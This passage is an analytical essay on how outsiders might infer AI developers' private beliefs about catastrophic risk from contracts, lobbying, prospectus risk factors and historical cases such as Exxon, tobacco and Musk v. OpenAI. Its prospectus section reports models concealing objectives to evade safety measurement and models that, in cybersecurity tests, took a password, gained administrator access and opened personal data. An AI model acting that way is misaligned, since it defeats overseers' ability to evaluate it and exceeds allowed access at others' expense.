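Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States.

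Anthropic lost the contract because it refused to drop this condition. After President Trump's order to federal agencies in February 2026, the Pentagon also labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted defense contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of further losses, because other customers may delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

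Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

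To calculate a floor from the refusal, an outsider would need to know how much Anthropic expected refusing to cost. The contract was worth $200 million, but Anthropic may not have foreseen the order to every agency or the supply-chain label. If it expected to lose only the contract, and a scandal over a misused model would have cost it $20 billion, refusing made financial sense as long as it lowered the chance of that scandal by at least one percentage point.

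The calculation also assumes that Anthropic was trying to avoid a loss. But someone who thinks mass surveillance is wrong would refuse to assist it even if the model worked perfectly and no scandal followed. The surveillance half of the refusal is therefore mainly evidence of a moral view, or of a wish to be seen to hold one.

Refusing to supply autonomous weapons could reflect a moral view, a risk estimate or both. One executive might object to any machine that kills without a human decision, while another might object only because current models would sometimes choose the wrong target. We could tell them apart by asking whether they would still object if tests showed that a model made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Only the second executive would drop the objection.

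The refusal therefore suggests that Anthropic's leaders cared about these two uses enough to give up substantial business. It is very weak evidence of whether they expect AI to escape human control, because a person could object strongly to surveillance while putting the chance of extinction at zero. It is still better evidence than a use restriction that nobody has challenged. On paper, Google's ban on high-risk activities covers more military uses than Anthropic's two conditions, but a company gives up no revenue by keeping a ban until a customer offers money to remove it.

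### Clauses that depend on artificial general intelligence

Some contracts depend on what AI will be able to do. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies changed the arrangement.

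| Date | Terms |
|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI plans to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner |
| 2023 | AGI means systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion in total |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI |
| April 2026 | Microsoft's license runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 |

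These clauses are evidence about when the companies expect AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". With hypothetical payments of $5 billion a year from 2027, OpenAI would owe $10 billion under the old terms if the panel verified AGI at the end of 2028, and $40 billion if it did so at the end of 2034. Under the new terms, payments end after 2030 and total $20 billion in both cases, so the change helps OpenAI only if AGI comes after 2030.

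OpenAI's agreement to the change is therefore some evidence that it did not expect the panel to verify AGI long before then. The evidence is weak because the companies changed several terms together, and OpenAI also gained a cap on its total payments and the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft had the opposite interest in the date and emphasized predictability in its announcement, so both companies may have preferred a fixed date to an argument over what counts as AGI.

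None of this shows how dangerous they thought AGI would be. A model could earn $100 billion from customer service and advertising without being able to hurt anyone, and one that helped someone build a weapon might earn almost nothing.

### Agreements that keep employees quiet

A developer's efforts to keep former employees quiet are weak evidence that it fears its models are dangerous, even though those employees know more about managers' beliefs than customers do. Suppose a developer pays a departing researcher $500,000 to promise not to criticize it, and thinks public criticism would cost it $50 million. It must think the promise lowers the chance of that criticism by at least one percentage point. But the criticism could concern bullying, a weak product or a dangerous model, and companies with nothing dangerous to hide also pay for silence. An agreement that specifically barred staff from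 discussing safety tests would be better evidence that the developer was worried about the results.

A developer that withdraws such an agreement after a newspaper exposes it may only be limiting the embarrassment, but that explanation is less plausible if it withdraws the agreement before anyone complains. In either case, the withdrawal makes a former employee's silence stronger evidence that they aren't worried about safety. Suppose half of the people who leave are worried, and only worried people speak out. If an agreement reduces the share of worried people who speak out to 10%, a silent former employee has a 47% chance of being worried. If 60% would speak out once released from the agreement, that chance falls to 29%.

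### Bills that limit or extend liability

Only a law can limit what a developer owes to people it has no contract with, as the Price–Anderson Act did for nuclear operators. Suppose a developer could lose $20 billion in an accident, and a bill would cap its liability at $1 billion. Lobbying costs $10 million and raises the bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points. If the accident happens, lobbying saves the developer an expected $1.9 billion, so it is worthwhile if the developer thinks the chance of an accident is about 0.53% or more.

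Now suppose the bill would also save the developer $150 million in legal fees and insurance premiums. A tenth of that is $15 million, which is more than the lobbying would cost. The developer would support the bill even if it thought an accident was impossible, so its support could come from real fear or from ordinary cost-cutting.

The kind of liability cap a developer requests can help show whether it mainly fears a catastrophe or mainly wants lower costs. A developer that fears a catastrophe might accept full liability for everyday errors in return for a limit on liability for mass harm. One that wants lower costs would care more about limiting everyday claims, because it expects to pay those. Refusing to build without a cap would be stronger evidence of fear than lobbying for one, because the developer would be giving up revenue.

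Opposition to a bill that extends liability is equally ambiguous. Google, OpenAI and Meta may have fought California's Senate Bill 1047 because they feared causing a disaster or because they expected expensive paperwork. Support for such a bill can even suggest that a developer thinks accidents are very unlikely, since it would then expect the extra liability to cost little. A developer too small to pay for a disaster also has little to lose by supporting the bill.

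### When a term is worth reading closely

A contract term is most informative when it differs from both the developer's standard form and its rivals' terms. Lawyers often reuse a form for years, and competition can force every developer to offer the same promise, so a term that matches both the form and rivals' terms may reveal nothing about anyone's beliefs.

Suppose a developer normally lets drug companies use its model for any lawful research. One customer offers an extra $10 million a year for help with redesigning viruses, but the developer turns this down and writes a ban on that work into the contract. Two rivals accept the same request. If misuse of the research would cost the developer $5 billion, its refusal implies that it thinks the work would raise the yearly chance of that loss by at least 0.2 percentage points. The law probably didn't require the refusal, since two rivals accepted,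 and the developer probably wasn't seeking publicity if the ban became public only through a lawsuit. It might still have refused on moral grounds, which an outsider could check by seeing whether it later allowed the work under stricter laboratory controls.

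## Reading disclosures to investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers what could go wrong. It does this in a *prospectus*, the document that investors read before they buy, where each warning is called a *risk factor*. Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26, 2026. Misjudging a danger in a prospectus can cost the company billions of dollars, whereas an executive who makes the same mistake in a blog post risks embarrassment.

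### Why lawyers warn about so much

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the filing left out an important fact it should have included, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover at most the offering price of the shares. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company and some existing shareholders planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, so the limit would be about $64 billion at the top price.

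A warning is cheap by comparison. If one extra paragraph made investors pay $1 million less for the whole offering (an invented figure), lawyers would still want it if it lowered the chance of losing that lawsuit by even 1 in 64,000 ($1 million divided by $64 billion).

The legal test for what to include also combines how likely an uncertain event is with how much it would affect the company (*Basic v. Levinson*, US Supreme Court, 1988). The top of Anthropic's IPO price range values the company at $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026). If its lawyers counted any expected loss above $1 billion as important, they would include any event with more than about a 0.07% chance of destroying the company.

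Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation for a warning about human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. But the warning could still protect Anthropic if its shares fell for a lesser reason, such as governments restricting AI after a public scare. Omitting the danger would also have been awkward, because Anthropic's chief executive had publicly estimated its probability. Six weeks before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would word the warning.

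People selling shares have the opposite interest, because alarmed investors pay less. *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026) reports that Amodei was promising investors an "age of miracles" in mid-November. A prospectus's wording is therefore a compromise between lawyers who want more warnings and sellers who want calmer ones.

A risk factor in a prospectus is good evidence that managers or their lawyers couldn't dismiss a danger, but not that they thought it likely. The law punishes a company for leaving out a real danger, but seldom for including an unlikely one. The State of AI, a news site, is therefore only half right to treat a prospectus as a legal statement of what managers believe could go wrong. It contrasts this with Anthropic's earlier talk of existential risk, which it argues did the company little harm and even helped its brand.

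### What Anthropic told investors

The most quoted warning in the prospectus is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan notes that Anthropic acknowledged this concern exists even "within our organization". We can't tell from that phrase whether the executives share the concern or only know that some of their staff do. The warning also gives no probability, so an executive could honestly sign it whether they put the chance at 0.1% or 25%.

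Some of the other warnings are more specific. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around certain safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. As a result, its ability to measure whether the models are *aligned*, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended, "may decline". This is more awkward to tell investors than a general warning that AI might endanger humanity, because Anthropic relies on those measurements to decide whether a model is safe to release. A developer that had never seen such behavior would have little reason to copy the warning, so its inclusion is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's managers have some doubts about their own tests.

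Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. Outsiders can now tell that the managers knew about these failures when they judged the risk, but not how much weight they gave them.

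Other warnings concern the cost of precautions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. Anthropic also said that its models' capabilities might advance faster than it could develop safeguards for them. In the break-even formula, the warning about testing is evidence about C, the cost of a precaution, not about the probability of an accident.

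Anthropic has a legal reason to mention that cost. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that such a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of the people it affects. Shareholders who had read this would find it harder to complain if Anthropic later delayed a profitable model for safety reasons.

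On insurance, EconoTimes reports that Anthropic doubted insurers' expertise as well as their capacity.

### What the length can show

Mills compared the number of words that companies going public had devoted to risk factors.

| Company | Words of risk factors |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 |
| Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers | 50,400 |
| Meta (filed as Facebook in 2012) | 15,600 |

Anthropic wrote more than four times as much as Meta, but only about 40% more than Quantinuum, which nobody expects to cause a catastrophe. Much of Anthropic's text also covers matters unrelated to dangerous models, such as its unusual share classes, its dispute with the Pentagon and its financial commitments. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. With this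 much to explain, Anthropic would have written a long prospectus even if its products were harmless.

Length does carry some information, however. American companies have had to include risk factors in their annual reports since 2005. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it. Companies more exposed to a particular type of risk also gave that type a larger share of their text. Investors appeared to use the information when they priced the shares.

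This suggests that outsiders should look more at how much of a filing concerns catastrophe than at the total amount of risk disclosure. But Campbell and colleagues studied ordinary business risks, such as lawsuits and debt, where a company's records can show its exposure. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so we don't know whether companies write about them in proportion to what their managers believe.

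### Candid or calming?

Mills calls the prospectus "unusually candid" and says Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in a prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment as a fairly ordinary problem, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

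Both can be right, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies that had gone public and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what its own people say elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for inferring private beliefs. Someone who had read only the prospectus would probably infer a lower estimate of the risk than someone who had heard the odds that Amodei and Evan Hubinger have given in public. Mowshowitz's point about grammar also matters, because a writer can use the passive voice to describe a fear without saying who has it.

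We can't tell from the gap which version is closer to the private estimate. Executives may soften their views for investors, or exaggerate them in public. A lawyer would also object to printing a 25% chance of disaster that no evidence could support in court. Amodei may also have his own reason for leaving out a number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. The essay is also more personal than the prospectus. In it, he recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all.

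Other companies' filings show that a mild warning reveals little about private beliefs. Microsoft told investors in its 2018 annual report that AI algorithms "may be flawed" and that biased data or controversial uses could damage its reputation. Alphabet warned in its report for 2018 that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal challenges, which might hurt its brands and revenue. Neither warning resembles Anthropic's, yet Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had in 2011 put the odds of disaster at up to 50%.

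Alphabet's investors in 2018 were mainly buying an advertising business, so its lawyers had less reason to dwell on advanced AI than Anthropic's lawyers did in 2026. If an outsider ranked developers' fears by the wording of their risk factors, the ranking would mostly reflect how much each company's business depended on frontier models and how much its executives had already said in public.

### Why changes matter more

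Lawyers reuse old wording, so most of any filing reflects habit. Comparing two versions of the same company's filing filters out much of that wording, because it appears in both.

Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) tested the value of such comparisons in *Lazy Prices* by measuring how similar American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 were to each company's previous ones. Companies that changed their wording a lot went on to have lower profits, more bankruptcies and worse share returns. An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed least and bet against those that changed most would have beaten standard benchmarks by up to 1.88 percentage points a month. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, which suggests that few investors were comparing versions.

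A small change to a prospectus can matter a great deal just before a company goes public. On May 9, 2012, nine days before its shares began trading, Facebook added that its daily users were increasing faster than the ads it showed them, because more people were using phones. Its shares sold for $38 and were worth less than half that by early September. Shareholders sued, alleging among other things that Facebook had described a loss of revenue as merely possible when it had already begun. A federal judge let the case continue in 2013, and Facebook settled for $35 million in 2018.

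Outsiders learn more from a change between versions than from the level of alarm in any one version. But companies also change their wording for reasons unrelated to a new belief. Rijo explains that companies usually file a first amendment to a prospectus either to answer comments from SEC staff or to update the accounts. The SEC later publishes its comment letters, so an outsider can eventually check whether the regulator asked for a particular sentence.

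### Three versions of Anthropic's warning

Anthropic's amendments allow a close comparison. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can reach this threshold if it sees or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Zinner followed the relevant warning through three filings in 15 days.

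| Filed | On noticing faster progress | On the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic "may not identify" an acceleration until after it has happened | No warning yet that it was close |
| November 2 | It had already failed to identify one in time | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, though no current model exceeds it |
| November 10 | Unchanged | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

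Anthropic lists Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, as still current in December. The company was therefore applying the same definition throughout that period, so the policy doesn't explain the change.

The change in the middle column probably came from the lawyers. After the Facebook case, they would have been uneasy about describing something that had already happened as a possibility. On October 26, Anthropic's managers very likely already knew about the missed acceleration, so the new wording discloses something they had known for some time and is weak evidence of any change in their beliefs.

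Anthropic's view of its own progress may have changed between November 2 and November 10, but eight days is a short time, and other things happened that week. On November 5 the evaluator METR published a review of the research section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had seen the unredacted version and calculated that its figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate, almost exactly the threshold. It thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that an outside group had found Anthropic developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Leaving the matter open would have looked worse once this was public.

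The share sale also created a deadline. Nolan reports that Anthropic set its price range and began presenting the offering to investors on November 10, the day it filed the new wording. A company has good legal reasons to settle an unfinished judgment before it starts taking orders. Managers had therefore reached this view by the filing date at the latest, and they may have held it for weeks.

It's also unclear whether the statement was meant to frighten investors or attract them. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that sceptics might see it as promotion, since a company that can use AI to build better AI may be worth far more. Mowshowitz's reading of the original filing supports the sceptics. He concludes that using AI to improve AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's lawyers and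 the people pitching it to investors may therefore both have wanted a strong statement.

If Anthropic had mainly wanted publicity, though, it would probably have announced the news more prominently. Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. The day before the filing, Anthropic had also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That is compatible with the filing, because the report was about a single model and the filing was about where the company expects its research to go. But a company trying to impress investors would probably have made stronger claims about its newest product.

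The three versions are therefore good evidence that Anthropic's managers expect AI to make their research go about twice as fast as it otherwise would, but weaker evidence about danger. Anthropic connects faster research with danger, warning that as it relies more on Claude, it may lose sight of processes that people then find difficult to understand and control. According to IT之家, the company also said it didn't intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that became possible, and was considering changing its policy to keep people in charge. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the managers' estimate of this risk was not falling in the autumn of 2026, but can't tell from either the old wording or the new how large it was.

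### When companies fail to report a known type of problem

Accounting offers a rare chance to measure how often companies report their own weaknesses. American law requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls (here meaning controls over financial reporting) every year. They must disclose any *material weakness*, a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go unnoticed.

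Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors caused by weak controls. The errors showed that the weaknesses had been real, but only about a third of the companies had reported them at the time, and that share fell over the years. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were larger or needed to raise money from outsiders, and both are true of Anthropic.

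With a reporting rate that low, a company's silence is not very reassuring. If 100 out of 1,000 companies have a material weakness and a third of them report it, 67 stay silent, along with the 900 that have nothing to report. A silent company then has about a 7% chance of having a weakness, down only slightly from 10% before we saw its report. The real reporting rate could be higher or lower, because Rice and Weber could study only weaknesses that had led to errors someone later found.

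Some managers who failed to report a weakness were probably hiding it, but others may not have known about it. Anthropic similarly admitted that it had missed an acceleration in its own research, so it couldn't have warned investors in time. A company that gives no warning could therefore as easily be unaware of a risk as confident that the risk is low.

Disclosures about AI risk are likely to be less reliable than those about accounting. Accountants have an agreed definition of a material weakness, outside auditors check the largest companies' controls, and a later correction to the accounts can show that the managers were wrong. Nothing equivalent exists for a developer's belief about catastrophe. The accounting evidence on Anthropic will also take time to arrive, because a newly listed company doesn't have to include its managers' assessment of its controls until its second annual report.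 If Anthropic lists its shares before the end of 2026, that report would be due in early 2028.

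## Testing the method on firms whose private beliefs became public

Outsiders can't yet check most of what AI developers privately believe, but lawsuits, archives and leaks have exposed what managers in some older industries knew. To test the method on these cases, we take a company whose internal documents later came out, list the controls an outsider could have seen before then, and ask whether the outsider would have correctly inferred what its managers believed.

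An inference counts as a hit if it matches the documents, and as a miss if the controls hid or contradicted what the documents record. A case is undecidable if a rival explanation fits the controls equally well, or if no document records the belief. The test concerns what managers believed, whether or not they were right. The documents' dates matter because a memo from 1980 can't show what a company believed in 1960.

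### Oil platforms and the rising sea

In 1989 Shell announced that it was redesigning a $3 billion North Sea gas platform because global warming would raise sea levels. The original deck stood 30 meters above the water, and Shell decided to raise it by a meter or two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* (2015). An internal Shell report from the year before had forecast a sea level rise of 60 to 70 centimeters (Franta, 2018). An outsider who inferred from the redesign in 1989 that Shell took warming seriously would have been right.

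The redesign doesn't show that Shell thought damage was likely. Suppose the extra height cost $15 million (an invented figure) and a wave reaching the deck would have cost Shell the whole $3 billion. The change was worth making if it lowered the chance of such a wave by at least half a percentage point over the platform's life.

By the mid-1990s Shell had joined the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on emissions. In 1995 the coalition stated that "most scientists" questioned predictions that the polar ice caps would melt dangerously. Shell had noted in its own 1988 report that warming could help break up the West Antarctic Ice Sheet.

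Mobil was also a member. In 1996 its engineers designed a gas project off Nova Scotia to allow for a rise in sea level of half a meter over 25 years. A year later, Mobil ran newspaper advertisements claiming that scientists could not predict with certainty whether temperatures would increase at all. In 1995 the United Nations' climate panel expected a rise of about half a meter by 2100, so Mobil's figure was probably a safety margin rather than its engineers' best guess. An outsider who had seen the design could easily have overestimated the rise the engineers expected.

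Pressure from regulators could also explain several of these designs. In 1994 the engineers of Europipe, a gas pipeline to Germany part-owned by Shell and Exxon, called climate change a "most uncertain parameter" but included protections against it. One engineer told the Los Angeles Times that they did so partly to persuade the German authorities to approve the pipeline. Mobil's allowance appeared in a project that needed an environmental assessment for the Canadian government, and by the early 2000s Canada explicitly required companies to consider climate change. Shell's platform is the clearest evidence of a company's private beliefs, because the newspaper mentions no such pressure in that case.

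Exxon Mobil's spokesman said in 2015 that companies routinely plan for risks both "likely and unlikely". The break-even formula supports this defense for the platforms and pipelines, but the companies' internal forecasts are harder to explain this way.

### What Exxon's scientists forecast

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected every known temperature projection that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections and taken the other four from outside research.

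The researchers compared each projection with the warming that followed and counted it as accurate if the difference was within the statistical margin of error. By this test, 10 of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. Some documents contained several projections for different levels of emissions. When the researchers counted each such set as one, 10 of 12 (83%) were accurate. The average projection was 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matched the forecasts of independent scientists.

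Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, where 100% means a perfect match and 0% means no better than assuming no warming. The company's projections averaged 67%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

Managers had access to this work. According to The Conversation, a 1982 briefing containing one of the projections circulated widely among Exxon's management but was "not to be distributed externally". In 1981, a manager named Roger Cohen had warned in a memo that the company's long-term plans could have catastrophic effects for a substantial fraction of the world's population. Yet in 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". The documents show what managers could read but not always what they believed, and Raymond may have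 sincerely doubted the company's scientists.

An outsider looking at Exxon's controls would have found mixed evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic* (2015) reports that Exxon's engineers were planning for a warmer Arctic while its board called the likely effects of warming "very unclear". Exxon's climate research was also ambiguous evidence, because a company could fund such research out of fear of regulation alone. A 1980 Exxon plan, quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, called the research significant because governments might one day limit the burning of fossil fuels.

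Investor disclosures would have been a misleading guide to Exxon's private beliefs. Exxon Mobil first told shareholders in 2007 that climate change could hurt its business, about 30 years after its scientists began reporting projections of global warming. The companies that failed to report accounting weaknesses were similarly silent. Scientific journals were the better source, because all the projections after 1985 that Supran and colleagues found were in published papers.

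Exxon also kept selling oil throughout, even though its experts expected warming. Similarly, the fact that AI companies keep building doesn't prove that their executives expect no disaster.

### Tobacco and asbestos

Cigarette makers knew far more about their product than they showed. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. The public learned of the memo in 1994, after someone leaked thousands of the company's documents.

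In 1963 an outsider would have seen cigarettes with filters, which smokers had wanted since newspapers began reporting on cancer in the early 1950s. Customer demand explains the filters, so they aren't evidence that the companies privately believed smoking was dangerous. American companies put health warnings on their packs only when a law required them to, starting in 1966. They also paid for research through a joint committee while saying publicly that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. An outsider who looked only for costly precautions would have concluded that the companies were not very worried about their product.

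The break-even formula shows why the method failed here. Smokers bore most of the harm, and the precautions that would have helped them most, such as removing the nicotine, would have driven away customers. A company that fears lawsuits may also avoid precautions that look like an admission, so knowing more about a danger can lead it to adopt fewer visible controls.

The companies' investments are also weak evidence of what they privately believed. By 1970 Philip Morris had bought the brewer Miller, and the American Tobacco Company had renamed itself American Brands. But diversifying required no secret knowledge, because after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, anyone could see that cigarettes were a risky business to depend on.

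With asbestos, the visible signal came from a third party. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, reported in a US government bulletin that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined asbestos workers because they assumed the work was unhealthy. The insurers gave up premiums by refusing and had no asbestos to sell, so their refusal was good evidence of a hazard. They also had long experience of deaths in other dusty trades. Insurers that exclude AI today have no record of AI catastrophes to draw on, so their refusals are weaker evidence.

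The manufacturers' beliefs in 1918 are harder to establish. The best-known documents date from 1935, when the president of Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a lawyer at its rival Johns-Manville that the less said about asbestos, the better. Lawsuits made the letters public in the 1970s. They show that executives wanted to avoid publicity in 1935, but the manufacturers could have known much less 17 years earlier. The outsider of 1918 would have been right about the danger but unable to tell whether the manufacturers recognized it.

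### The Year 2000 repairs

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When the date came, there were few serious failures.

We can't tell from this outcome whether people had overestimated the risk or prevented the harm. Suppose a company's true chance of a serious failure was 40% without repairs, and the repairs removed 95% of that risk. It would then have had a 98% chance of a quiet new year. If its true chance of failure had been only 1%, the same repairs would have given it a 99.95% chance of a quiet new year. A quiet new year is almost equally likely in both cases, so seeing one should barely change anyone's estimate of the original risk.

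Comparing companies that made repairs with similar ones that didn't would be more informative. Some countries that started late and spent much less, including Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures, which suggests that others overspent. But these countries generally depended less on vulnerable computers, and they could use software that others had already paid to correct.

Any overspending could have been an honest mistake. The spending also doesn't prove that executives were afraid, because customers wanted assurances, US securities regulators expected companies to report on their preparations, and many firms needed new computers anyway. If AI developers spend heavily on safeguards and no catastrophe follows, outsiders will have the same difficulty inferring what the developers believed.

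### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. A jury in Oakland, California, rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case made public evidence that outsiders usually lack, including messages the founders wrote to each other at the time, though the verdict didn't settle what anyone believed about AI risk. The table draws on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and on The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

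| Date | What leaders wrote in private | What outsiders could see around then |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman thinks it is "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and wants someone other than Google to do it first | Altman's blog post from February, calling superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence |
| October and November 2015 | Altman proposes a Safety Board as a "second key" for dangerous releases, and a bylaw requiring the board's consent to them | In December, a new nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges |
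| January 2016 | Sutskever expects OpenAI to become less open as it gets closer to building AI | A laboratory that promises to share its research |
| July 2017 | Sutskever sees "an actual chance" of AGI in as little as four years, given the right algorithm | Research on games and robots, and a safety team |
| September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever fear that Musk could gain "unilateral absolute control" over AGI | A nonprofit, which published a charter on safety and shared benefits the next April |

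Altman's email of May 2015 supports the idea that worried people build AI because they think stopping would achieve little. He wrote it before OpenAI existed, so he wasn't defending a business he already ran. But he was writing to a rich man known to fear AI, whose money he wanted, so the email may have been a sales pitch even though it was private.

Musk's statements and donations support the same conclusion. He wrote in November 2015 that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief". He gave OpenAI about $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017. In August 2017, during the argument over who would control the company, he agreed to withhold his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes OpenAI's argument that Musk did not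 object to a for-profit company when he thought he could control it. He may have both feared AI and wanted to control it.

The $1 billion pledge would have misled an outsider who took its size as a measure of the founders' fear. Musk had urged the others to announce far more than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. OpenAI's tax returns show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017, which together make up less than 5% of the pledge.

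OpenAI's openness would have been misleading too. Someone who saw it share research in early 2016 might have inferred that its leaders had little fear of misuse. But Sutskever privately accepted that if AI improved very suddenly, sharing everything could help an unscrupulous group build an unsafe system. He thought openness was right for the time being, at least for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup". In March Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* that acknowledged OpenAI might later hold back a dangerous technology but didn't mention recruitment.

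The founders' choice of a nonprofit was a more reliable signal, provided the outsider asked about the right harm. Much of the correspondence is about one person or company controlling AGI. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would gain that control, and Brockman and Sutskever feared that Musk would. In the emails described here, no one estimates the probability of extinction.

They do contain forecasts of progress, some of them badly wrong. In July 2017 Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. That month he also promised that OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, small changes to an image that fool an AI system, by the end of August. Exxon's scientists were much more accurate, but they were working from well-understood physics. Even if an outsider correctly infers what a developer's leaders believe, those beliefs may be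 wrong.

### When OpenAI's release gate failed

The trial also produced evidence about how OpenAI's safety reviews worked after it had products to sell. Rosie Campbell, a former member of its AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell didn't think this model posed a huge risk but worried about the precedent, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

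Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared another model to skip the board, as Futurism's *Under Oath* reports. An outsider who knew only that the board existed would have overestimated how much it constrained releases.

But neither episode shows how dangerous Altman thought the models were. An executive might skip a review because he considers the model harmless, or because he wants to launch it whatever the risk. Murati described her concern as Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Her description is evidence about his honesty with colleagues more than about his risk estimate.

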